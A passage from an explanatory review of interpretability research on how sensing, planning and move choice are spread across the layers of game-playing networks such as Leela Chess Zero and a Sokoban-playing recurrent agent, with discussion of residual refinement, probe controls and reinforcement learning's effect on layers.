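| Layer 14 (full network) | 5.8 | 0.2 | 24.7 | 37.0 |

The winning move already has the highest probability after layer 0, but this is weak evidence that the network has found the checkmate. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so the layer may just favour captures. The winning move's jump to 88% in layer 12 looks more like the result of look-ahead, because L12H12 brings in information about the third move in that layer. Cutting that single link lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The winning capture is still the most probable move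 after layer 13, but the queen's retreat to c8 becomes more probable in the last layer.

That retreat loses. When the network evaluates the position after each move, its value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and less than 1% after any other move. Across the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. But the network has to process each position separately to produce these estimates, which it doesn't do when it chooses a move in a single pass.

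The look-ahead mechanism seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same sequence of important squares that Jenner and colleagues had found. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The error seems to arise mostly in the last feed-forward step, since the network still solved 63.4% of forgotten puzzles just before it.

### Steering away from safety

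To find out what changes so late, the Fraunhofer researchers measured how the moves favoured in each layer would affect Stockfish's concepts, such as king safety. If a move m changes a concept by Δc(m), and a layer's policy gives the move a probability of π(m), the layer's preference for the concept is

Σ π(m) · Δc(m).

This is the average change that would result from picking moves by that layer's policy. The early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the opponent's king, while the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

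The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a layer's activations. For each concept, they used positions from ordinary games to find the direction that would most increase the full network's preference for it. The best result came from steering layer 13 away from reducing the opponent's threats, with a push half as large as the layer's average activations. This raised the solve rate on the general set to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost, and recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

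The experiment shows that pushing the network towards riskier play can restore the right move, but it is weaker evidence about why the network dropped that move. Most of these puzzles reward a sacrifice, so riskier play would solve more of them whatever had caused the mistakes. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The researchers describe a preference for safety as a primary cause, but they have not found how the network implements it.

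When they ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. This rules out the possibility that the policy head, which learns to match the search, avoids these sacrifices because the search does too. Playing safe probably helps the network in ordinary games but leads it to the wrong move in unusual positions. The last layer still improves play overall, adding almost 600 points to the network's tournament rating.

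### Does every layer have a move to read?

The policy head turns any activations it receives into probabilities for the legal moves. Every layer therefore yields a policy, even if it represents no preference among moves, and the lens may show a choice where the activations serve another purpose. With so many layers, some would also give the right move by luck, which would inflate the number of forgotten puzzles.

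The tournament is the best evidence against the first worry, because arbitrary moves would not become stronger layer by layer. The researchers also checked their decision to leave out the constants from the later rescaling steps. Keeping them changed the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points in any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same. The patching results address the worry about luck, at least partly. They show that look-ahead supports the correct move in many forgotten puzzles, and they come from the full network's output, without the lens.

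These checks make it unlikely that the intermediate policies are meaningless, but a layer's top move may not be its choice for the next move. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the lens favoured the rook's move to h6 in layer 12. The researchers suggest this move might be attractive because it pins a pawn. But h6 is also where the rook gives checkmate on the third move, and Leela stores information about the third move on its target square, so the lens may have shown a move planned for later as though it were the next one.

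The lens can also miss progress. In patching experiments, the third move's square was highly important in layers 10 and 11, where the tournament ratings barely rise. The middle layers may be doing a good deal of work on future moves that the policy head can't use until later layers convert it. If so, this partly explains the plateau in ratings, and the network's analysis may improve more steadily than its ratings do.

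### Judging and choosing in the same layers

Leela's layers are partly specialized. Information about the third move matters most in the middle layers, and the final choice forms mainly in the last three. This is closer to each function having its own block of layers than anything the concept probes found in AlphaZero.

These functions still overlap in the early and late layers. Preferences among moves appear in layer 0, long before look-ahead has much effect, and the late layers still change the balance between attack and safety while selecting a move. The evidence for these late changes is indirect, since researchers inferred them from the moves each layer favours. But the shared torso also feeds the value head, so its last layers can't serve move choice alone. Jenner and colleagues found that their look-ahead results also hold for the value output.

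Layer 14, the last layer, comes closest to a layer for action selection. Cruz found that future moves suddenly get harder to read there, probably because the heads no longer need them. But layer 14 also replaces winning sacrifices with quieter moves more often than any other layer does. If the reason is a preference for safety, danger still affects the choice of move even at this stage.

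## What happens when an agent runs its input through the same layers many times?

Leela uses each of its 15 layers once per position, so a layer's number also gives its place in the order of processing. Some agents have only a few layers and run them several times before each move. In these agents, layer 2 may do one thing on its first run and another on its third, so we have to ask what it does on each run.

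The best-studied agents of this kind play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network design, called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They gave the agent no simulation of the game and no search procedure, yet a version with three layers learned to solve 99% of new levels.

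### Three layers, nine steps

The layers of a DRC network are convolutional layers with memory. Each layer stores two sets of maps, h and c, with 32 channels each and one value per square of the board. When the layer runs, it updates them as

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j,
h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The layer computes f, i, j and o with convolutions over the current image, the latest h of the layer before it and its own previous h. Roughly, f controls how much of the old memory stays, i and j determine what the layer adds, and o determines what it passes on.

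One run through all the layers is a pass. The standard agent, DRC(3,3), has three layers and makes three passes per move, which gives nine steps of computation. If G is one pass, e the encoded image and s the network's whole memory, then

s_new = G(G(G(s_old, e), e), e).

The weights are the same in every pass, and the memory carries over to the next move. Every layer receives the image on every pass, and layer 1 also receives layer 3's output from the previous pass. Layer 1 on the third pass can therefore build on what layer 3 computed on the first, so a computation's depth depends on both the layer and the pass.

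Guez and colleagues also tried other ways to divide nine steps between layers and passes. Nine layers with one pass learned more slowly at first but ended up performing about as well, while one layer with nine passes performed worse. They then made trained agents wait at the start of a level, which gave the network extra passes over an unchanged image. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, so the extra passes must continue work that the earlier ones had not finished.

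### A plan laid out on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied what the extra passes add. Their DRC(3,3) agent plays on an 8 by 8 board. It receives each square's state directly, such as wall, box or empty target, so the network needs to do little sensory processing, as in chess.

The probes tested for two concepts at every square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". Both are conceptual because the same board would require different moves if the player could pull boxes. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square being probed.

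Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be accurate without finding any path. Bush and colleagues therefore computed a score for each of the five possible answers,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and averaged the five. P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and R is the share of the squares with that answer that the probe finds. Probes on the raw input averaged only 0.23 for the agent's path and 0.25 for the boxes' paths. The first two rows of the table give the averages for the network's layers.

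| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, agent's path | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Probe score, boxes' paths | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Agent redirected | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent redirected, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box redirected | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box redirected, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

All three layers represent the plan about equally well. When the probes could also use the eight neighbouring squares, they scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the boxes' paths at every layer. The network doesn't seem to store the plan as a list of moves. Probes that predicted the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw input.

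The other rows of the table report interventions. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally it chose the short one. They then changed the activations g at chosen squares to

g′ = g + w,

where w is the direction that a probe had learned for one answer. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way.

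The probe directions worked far better than random vectors of similar size, so the agent acts on these plans. The results are weaker evidence of which layer makes the plan, because a change in any layer soon reaches the others. The boxes' paths were easiest to read in layer 2 but easiest to change in layer 3.

### Plans that grow with each pass

Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra passes, and read its plan after each pass. In all three layers, the plan became a better predictor of the agent's later behaviour. In some levels, the network began with a short route that couldn't work and replaced it with a longer one, or first assigned two boxes to the same target and then separated them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, which it sometimes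 ignored.

In a set of corridor levels, the agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. Each level has a box beside a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting moves when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the probes showed a path growing back from the far end, and the agent's plan for the nearer box changed once that path reached the entrance.

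### Channels that hold a path

Probes can show that a plan is present without showing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected the channels and weights directly. They studied a DRC(3,3) network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The network learned on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes. Its input is an image with one coloured pixel per square, so its only sensory work is to tell the colours apart and register where each object is.

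Many individual channels hold part of the plan. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. The next table counts all 96 channels of h by layer, using their labels.

| What the channels represent | Function | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | sensory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
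| Paths of boxes | conceptual | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Paths of the agent | conceptual | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Paths in several directions | conceptual | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Next action | action selection | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Unexplained | | 11 | 8 | 2 |

Every layer has both sensory and conceptual channels. Action selection is the only function with its own layer, though it accounts for just 8 of that layer's 32 channels.

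Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes across the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to a short-term channel once the agent has made the earlier push.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what some channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from a single observation. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore hold most of the plan, though the others also hold some useful information.

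Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels on 10,000 moves to try to make the agent take a different next action. This succeeded in about 99% of cases for the next-action channels, 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. Edits based on probes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

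### How a path grows from both ends

A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel affects another. In this network, some kernels move a path activation one square in the direction of travel, and others move it one square back.

Suppose a corridor has six squares, A to F, with a box on A and the target on F. The network senses the box and the target in the image, and this activates the "box right" channel at A, where the box starts, and at E, the last square it must leave. The kernels extend the first segment from A to B and the second from E back to D, and then the two segments meet at C. Negative contributions at F stop the path from running past the target. The activations at A to E are conceptual, because nothing in the image marks these squares as a route.

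Other kernels turn a path by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the kernels for going straight, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks them. Each convolution extends a path by one square, and all three layers have path channels, so a path can grow by several squares in a single pass.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activations, which the kernels carry back along the path. This weakens the path, and another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by making the negative values positive. The change prevented the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. In short-term channels, negative values also help select the strongest direction at each square,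 because the channels for different directions suppress each other.

The network seems to prefer short routes because a short path normally connects first and suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a head start on two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, so that both were two squares short of the target. The network then chose the longer one.

### One level, pass by pass

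Taufeeque and colleagues traced a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. The agent moves after every third pass. The last column of the table is based on their general account of how the network picks its moves.

| Pass | Sensory | Conceptual | Action selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | the image shows the agent, box and target | both routes appear, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box | pass 2 marks the first move on the agent's square |
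| 3 | the same image enters again | both routes grow from the box and the target | the mark spreads to every square, and the agent moves |
| 4–5 | a new image shows the agent's new position | the routes continue to grow | pass 5 marks the second move |
| 6 | the same image enters again | "down" suppresses "right" at the box | the agent makes its second move |
| 7–8 | a new image enters | the chosen route finishes growing | pass 8 marks the third move |

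"Down" wins the tie because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly. By then, the agent has already made its first move, so it starts acting before its plan is complete. Sensing also continues during planning, since each new image removes the part of the path that the agent has just completed.

### Larger levels

If this account is right, changing the weights that extend paths should change how far the agent can plan. The output head works only on 10 by 10 boards, so for larger ones Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next action. On large boards, path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers then multiplied by 1.2 the weights that the layers use to pass on and update h.

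With this change, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of a level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. The paper's main text gives the factor for a 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

The result supports the idea that long plans fail because their activations fade. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone are responsible, because strengthening only their kernels helped less. The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. But Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, so these are not specific to one training run.

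### Layers, channels or passes?

In DRC(3,3), function is separated mainly by channel. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects currently on the board. The average correlation was 0.71 for the channels that represent positions, and adding the agent's future moves raised it only to 0.77. For the box path channels, the same addition raised it from 0.21 to 0.66. The division isn't perfect, since one channel in layer 3, for instance, responds positively to targets and negatively to squares that boxes will cross.

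How much the layers differ depends on the design. Bush and colleagues also examined an agent with nine layers and one pass per move. Probes reliably detected the boxes' paths only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. In a network with 24 residual blocks and no memory, probe scores peaked around layer 10 for the boxes' paths and around layer 16 for the agent's path. Both networks seem to plan the boxes' paths before the agent's, though the two stages overlap. An agent with a single layer and nine passes also represented both kinds of path in that layer. These comparisons use one network of each design, and the nine-layer and single-layer agents had less training than DRC(3,3).

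Functions are also divided between passes, most clearly in the selection of an action. On the first of the three passes in each move, channel 27 of layer 3 marks the agent's position. On the last pass, it becomes active across the whole board if the agent is about to go left. Averaging its activations over all three passes would therefore mix a sensory signal with one that selects an action.

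## Why do sensory and conceptual processing overlap in depth?

In the Sokoban agent, all three layers contain channels for the positions of objects and channels for planned paths. This kind of overlap has at least four plausible causes. Some facts take more steps to compute than others. Residual connections carry partial results forward. Training evaluates the network's outputs, regardless of where in the network each step happens. Updates based on the reward change the early layers as well as the late ones. Parts of this explanation follow from how the networks are built, and experiments on image classifiers support other parts. But the studies of agents don't separate the four causes, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

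### Some facts are ready before others

Suppose an agent drives a simulated car and has to brake for pedestrians and at red lights. Its first layer can detect four things straight from the pixels: a red light (r), a stop line just ahead (n), a round shape (h) and two upright lines beneath it (g). Each activation is 1 if the thing is there and 0 if it isn't. The second layer combines them in pairs:

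pedestrian = max(0, h + g − 1),
must stop = max(0, r + n − 1).

Each result is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The third layer adds the two results, and the car brakes if the sum is at least 1.

Layer 2 computes both a sensory feature, "pedestrian", and a conceptual one, "must stop", using the same arithmetic. "Pedestrian" is sensory because the person would still be there under different traffic rules. "Must stop" is conceptual because under other rules a red light could mean "go". Both are computed in layer 2 because a pedestrian takes two steps to detect, while "must stop" can be computed from the light and the stop line, which layer 1 has already detected.

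To keep sensory and conceptual processing apart, layer 2 would have to copy r and n unchanged and leave the traffic rule to layer 3. A fourth layer would then choose the action. With only three layers, layer 3 would have to both apply the rule and choose the action, so the overlap would move to layer 3.

The example follows a general rule. If D(f) is the earliest layer in which a fact f can appear, then

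D(f) = 1 + the largest D among the facts that f combines.

Facts computed directly from the pixels have a D of 1. Sensing and judging can share a layer whenever the earliest judgement has a D no larger than that of the last sensory fact. This derivation shows only that overlap is possible, since a network could leave a fact unused for several layers. Trained agents may start judging as soon as they can, but this is a conjecture, though a reasonable one for networks with few spare layers.

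### How far an activation can reach

In a convolutional network, some facts take more layers to compute partly because they involve objects that are far apart. An activation can relate two objects only if its receptive field covers both. The table gives the width of that field in the CoinRun network, calculated from the network's filter sizes rather than taken from a published measurement. A filter k positions wide adds (k − 1)·s pixels, where s is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring positions on the map. Each step that halves the map adds s pixels and then doubles s.

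| Convolutional layer | Calculation | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 7 |
| 2nd | 7 + 1 + 4·2 | 16 |
| 3rd | 16 + 4·2 | 24 |
| 4th | 24 + 2 + 4·4 | 42 |
| 5th | 42 + 4 + 4·8 | 78 |

The image is 64 pixels wide, with the character always in the centre. An activation in the second layer can relate the character to an enemy 10 pixels away. An enemy 20 pixels away requires the third layer, and one 30 pixels away requires the fourth. The network can therefore compute the same relation at three depths, including the third layer, which also has its clearest object detectors. Even in the fifth layer, with the usual padding at the edges, an activation in the corner of the map covers only about two-thirds of the image's width.

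This arithmetic gives the earliest layer that could perform a computation, but the network may perform it later. A few pixels can be enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw, so the first or second layer could probably do it, but the interpretable detectors were in the third. The network may also not need to relate the character to an enemy within one receptive field. The character is always at the centre, so a dense layer can work out the distance from the enemy's position on the map.

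In AlphaZero, each block contains two 3-by-3 convolutions. Each convolution lets information travel one square in any direction, so a block extends the reach by two squares. Information about a bishop in one corner needs four blocks to reach the opposite corner, seven steps away, or three blocks if another convolution comes before the first block. With that extra convolution, layer 1 has a reach of three squares, which matches the diagonal moves of up to three squares that researchers found there.

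McGrath and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why probes for threats improve gradually across layers. A probe can detect a capture of the queen in an early layer if the capturing piece stands next to her, but only in a later layer if it attacks from across the board. The share of captures that a probe can find in each layer's test set therefore grows with depth.

By the fourth block at the latest, every square can influence every other, so limited reach can't explain why probes for mate threats keep improving through all 20 blocks. The Hex network and Leela can relate any two cells or squares from their first layer, but they also spread their processing over many layers.

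### Unfinished results that travel forward

In symbols, a block with a residual connection computes

x_l = x_(l−1) + F_l(x_(l−1)).

Here x_l stands for the activations after block l, and F_l is what the block computes. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write this out for three blocks:

x_3 = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + F_3(x_2).

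The third block receives x_2, which contains the original input x_0 and the results of the first two blocks. It can therefore still process raw input that the first two did not. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output.

Veit and colleagues tested how much the blocks depend on each other in a trained image classifier with 54 residual blocks. Removing a single block hardly changed its accuracy, except at the few blocks that shrink the feature maps. In contrast, removing any one layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. They also changed the order of blocks in the residual network, and its error rate rose only gradually with the number of swaps. If each block needed the finished output of the one before it, removing or reordering blocks should have ruined the network's accuracy.

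One interpretation is that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallower networks. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed instead that the blocks between two changes in feature-map size form a stage and all estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate, and the others improve it. They add that the match between layers and levels of abstraction was only ever an implicit assumption, and cite a textbook which notes that computing a concept can take many more steps than there are concepts.

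If the blocks in a stage refine one feature, the difference between each block's estimate and the value the stage is converging on should average zero over many images. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 photographs with a 50-layer classifier. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement if the value used for comparison comes from the stage's last block, because any series of additions gets closer to its own end point.

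Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a reason for refinement. Let loss(x_k) be the error that the network would make if its output head read the activations after block k directly, as in the logit lens. If each block makes only a small change, then

loss(x_N) ≈ loss(x_k) + Σ F_l(x_(l−1)) · ∇loss(x_(l−1)),

where the sum runs over the blocks after k, and the gradient ∇loss points in the direction that would increase the error fastest. Training lowers the left side, so it favours blocks whose products on the right are negative. Each block is pushed to reduce the error a little, starting from whatever the previous blocks have left.

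The products were indeed negative for every block measured, most clearly for the later ones. Accuracy also rose gradually when the classifier's output head was attached after successive blocks. Many of the images whose classification a late block corrected were borderline cases, where changing a probability by less than 10 percentage points was enough to flip the answer.

The first blocks behaved differently in two of the four designs. They changed the activations by up to twice the activations' own size, and removing them ruined the classifier. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to compute new features while later ones refine them, so even in these networks a block's function depends partly on its depth.

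*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, also supports refinement. It points to self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for the removal of earlier ones, as a sign that several layers do similar work. Because of self-repair, the effect of removing a layer can understate what that layer normally contributes.

Experiments have shown that one function can extend over many blocks in image classifiers. But everything a classifier does is sensory. To explain overlap in an agent, we also have to assume that judging starts from rough estimates while sensing is still improving them. This is a conjecture, and the evidence from Leela is mixed. Leela ranks moves from its first layer on, but its early rankings often run opposite to the final one, which doesn't look like steady refinement of a single estimate. A function can also spread across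 layers without residual connections. InceptionV1 has none, and its curve detectors extend through four layers.

### Different arrangements with the same loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from their targets. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) notes that ordinary training applies the loss only at the final layer and updates the earlier layers through the chain rule, the calculus rule for passing a change back through a series of steps.

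Two small networks show what this leaves undecided. An agent has to judge the danger from an enemy. The input gives the enemy's distance d and the distance s the enemy can cover before the agent escapes, both nonnegative. The danger is max(0, s − d), and the value estimate is V = 1 − 0.1 × danger.

The first network computes the danger in layer 1 and passes it through layer 2. The second copies s and d in layer 1 and computes the danger in layer 2. If s is 5 and d is 3, both compute a danger of 2 and a value of 0.8. Their results match on every other input too, so their losses are always equal.

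The judgement can also be partly in each layer. Let layer 1 pass on s, d and its own estimate z = max(0, s − d), and let layer 2 compute

max(0, a·z + (1 − a)·(s − d)).

If the enemy can reach the agent, z and the result both equal s − d. If it can't, z is 0 and s − d is zero or negative, so the result is 0. This holds for any a from 0 to 1, so we can gradually move the judgement from the second layer to the first without changing the loss.

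This result is exact for these networks, and similar rearrangements exist in larger ones. In practice, the regularisation terms in AlphaZero's loss, which typically penalise large weights, can favour one arrangement over another, as can the random starting weights. But neither treats sensing and judging differently, so each function would get its own layer only by accident.

A network can use this freedom only if it has more layers than the task needs, and many networks seem to have more. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer image classifier that computes ten residual functions side by side in each block. Its error rate on a standard test was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of a 110-layer network with the same number of weights. At 8 layers the error rate rose to 7.37%, so some depth was necessary. *On residual network depth* (2025) cites a similar result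 for networks with fewer but wider layers, whose inventors argued that extra layers in very deep networks add little.

Adding layers can also spread out a computation without changing its order. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper language model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. The paper concludes that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. It also found that layers in the second half do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers.

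The CoinRun networks fit this explanation, since object detectors were spread across several layers in the network with 12 convolutional layers and gathered in one layer in the network with five. In the driving example, however, the overlap comes from having too few layers. Both effects may be real. A shallow network may have to begin conceptual processing before sensory processing is complete, while a deep network has enough layers to separate the two but nothing requires it to. If so, overlap need not rise or fall steadily with depth, and training otherwise identical agents at several depths would show whether it does.

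### The reward reaches the early layers

The chain rule also determines what the early layers learn. For a weight w in the first layer of a network with N layers, the correction is proportional to

∂loss/∂w = (∂loss/∂x_N) · (∂x_N/∂x_1) · (∂x_1/∂w).

The first factor depends on how well the policy and value performed, so training changes an early filter according to its effect on them, not how well it describes the picture. When the two heads share a torso, the loss is the sum of a policy part and a value part, and each weight in the torso receives corrections from both. The same layer can therefore contain a feature that helps only the value estimate and another that helps only the choice of action.

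Residual connections link reward more directly to early layers. When Veit and colleagues measured the gradient in their 54-block classifier, most of it came through routes that crossed only about 5 to 17 blocks and skipped the rest.

Reward can therefore put task-specific features into early layers, but it doesn't have to. The CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels are an example, since they learned features for irrelevant background objects. The Pong agent whose convolutional layers stayed random is a counterexample. Image classifiers also receive corrections in every layer, but an agent's outputs are judgements and actions, so its early layers learn whatever serves those.

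### Does reinforcement learning move functions between layers?

Researchers can test this by comparing the same language model before and after reinforcement learning, which developers often apply after training the model to predict text.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. Their training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. One version of the model received a reward for correct decisions. Another received a bonus if completing its reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short.

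They then trained probes to predict the decision from the activations in every second layer. Before the reasoning began, the probes did about as well as probes trained on shuffled labels, at every depth in the original model and both trained versions. After the reasoning, the scores for all three models rose together and levelled off by about layers 16 to 20. Reinforcement learning had not changed the depth at which probes could read the decision.

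However, training had hardly changed anything else either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original model scored 0.536 and the trained ones 0.520 and 0.549, which Mendi and Bent treat as indistinguishable. In about 15 of every 16 groups of responses, every response received the same reward, so the group produced no correction. Training also lasted only 150 rounds and adjusted small added matrices instead of the full set of weights. Since it barely changed the model's behaviour, it was unlikely to rearrange the layers. The probes may also show where the model processes its own text rather than where it reaches a decision, because it has already written most of its argument by the end of the reasoning.

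*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found no shift. It probed five checkpoints from a training run for a signal that indicates errors. At each checkpoint, the probe's score was at chance in layer 0, peaked around layer 6 at an average of 0.983 out of 1, and declined towards the last layers. The checkpoints differed noticeably only at layer 13, where the signal was already fading.

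Other studies did find changes that depend on the layer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed a small language model as GRPO trained it on a game. In layer 12, a measure of how strongly the activations separate the turns of the game fell from 5,285 to 316. The separation was strong again in layers 17, 18 and 24 of the trained model. The middle layers came to represent how far the game had progressed, while the early and late layers changed less. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can change which layers information can be read from, though it comes from one small model.

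*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the features of a fixed set of sparse autoencoders over 13 checkpoints and found the largest changes near the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, though part of this difference may arise because activations often grow with depth in residual networks. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of the reasoning, which suggests that training changed the model's style more than how functions are divided among its layers.

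Changes in a layer's weights are a poor guide to changes in its function. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model, trained with reinforcement learning towards different goals. Their weights differed by nearly the same amount in almost every layer. But when the researchers swapped layers between the versions, the first and last 16 had almost no effect on behaviour. The middle 32 accounted for the whole difference in behaviour, and eight of those accounted for roughly half of it. The early layers had changed, as the chain rule predicts, but those changes contributed little to the difference in behaviour.

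Researchers can also freeze some layers during training to find out which ones have to change. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. Freezing the late layers eliminated the gains from reinforcement learning. The gains therefore depended on changes to those layers, but earlier layers may also help carry out the function that improved.

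These studies cover different models and tasks, and they disagree about whether the middle or late layers matter most. They offer little evidence that reinforcement learning rearranges the early layers. But all of these models had learned most of their features from text or images before reinforcement learning began. An agent that starts from random weights must also learn its features from reward. The closest comparison for that case is the pair of Go networks, where imitation and reinforcement learning produced the same order of concepts. The two networks had different designs, though, so a cleaner test would train one design with each method.

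### Could the overlap be an artefact?

In the Sokoban agent, the positions of boxes are clearly sensory and the planned routes are clearly conceptual, so the overlap there can't be due to how researchers label features. Labeling might explain the overlap where a feature, such as an attacked knight, could count as either.

A more serious problem with probes is that a residual connection can carry a sensory fact to the last layer without further processing. A probe will then find the fact in every layer, and they will all appear to do sensory processing. To show that a layer does sensory processing, we should therefore also check that it improves on its input, for instance by making the fact easier to read. Even then, the layer may only have changed the fact's format.

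A probe can also succeed by picking up something other than the concept it is meant to detect. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, a probe could predict the model's decision before the model began to reason, scoring 0.664 where guessing gives 0.5. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so most of what the probe had found was already in the text and isn't evidence of an early decision. In another test, probes had to name one of five types of situation. Guessing gives 20%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 29%, so a score slightly above 20% would not have shown that a probe had detected the type of situation.

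Mendi and Bent also chose the best layer on one set of data and computed its final score on another. Otherwise, one of the many layers would probably have scored well by luck. Few of the probe studies of game-playing agents use all of these controls.

Probes can overstate the overlap between functions, but they can also understate it. A function can seem to stop at a layer where only the format of its results changes.

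The best evidence that the overlap is real comes from experiments that don't rely on probes, such as editing path channels in the Sokoban agent and zeroing activations in the Heist agent. The overlap is less certain in AlphaZero and Leela, where some of the apparent overlap may be later layers passing along piece positions without processing them.

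## Can the two be kept apart, and how can a function be studied when it spans layers?

Training on reward usually adjusts all of an agent's layers together, which is one reason sensing and judging end up in the same ones. To keep sensing and judging apart, a designer can divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a controller, which turns that list into an action. The designer then trains the two parts differently or restricts what passes between them. The designs tried so far separate sensing from judging only partly, so it also helps to be able to study a function without assigning it to a layer.

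### Encoders that learn nothing from reward

One option is to train the encoder on its own objective, such as reconstructing the image from its output, and to use reward only to train the controller. The encoder then can't learn any judgements from reward. But its training doesn't favour the parts of the image that matter in the game. Atari agents often receive frames of 7,056 pixels (84 by 84), and the ball in Pong covers only a few of them, so an encoder could leave out the ball and still reconstruct nearly the whole image correctly.

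The Pong agent in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is an extreme case, since its convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and were not trained on any objective. It scored +19.4 out of a possible +21, so a trained encoder could have added at most 1.6 points. Pong is an easy game, though, and freezing the layers may lower the score more in harder games.

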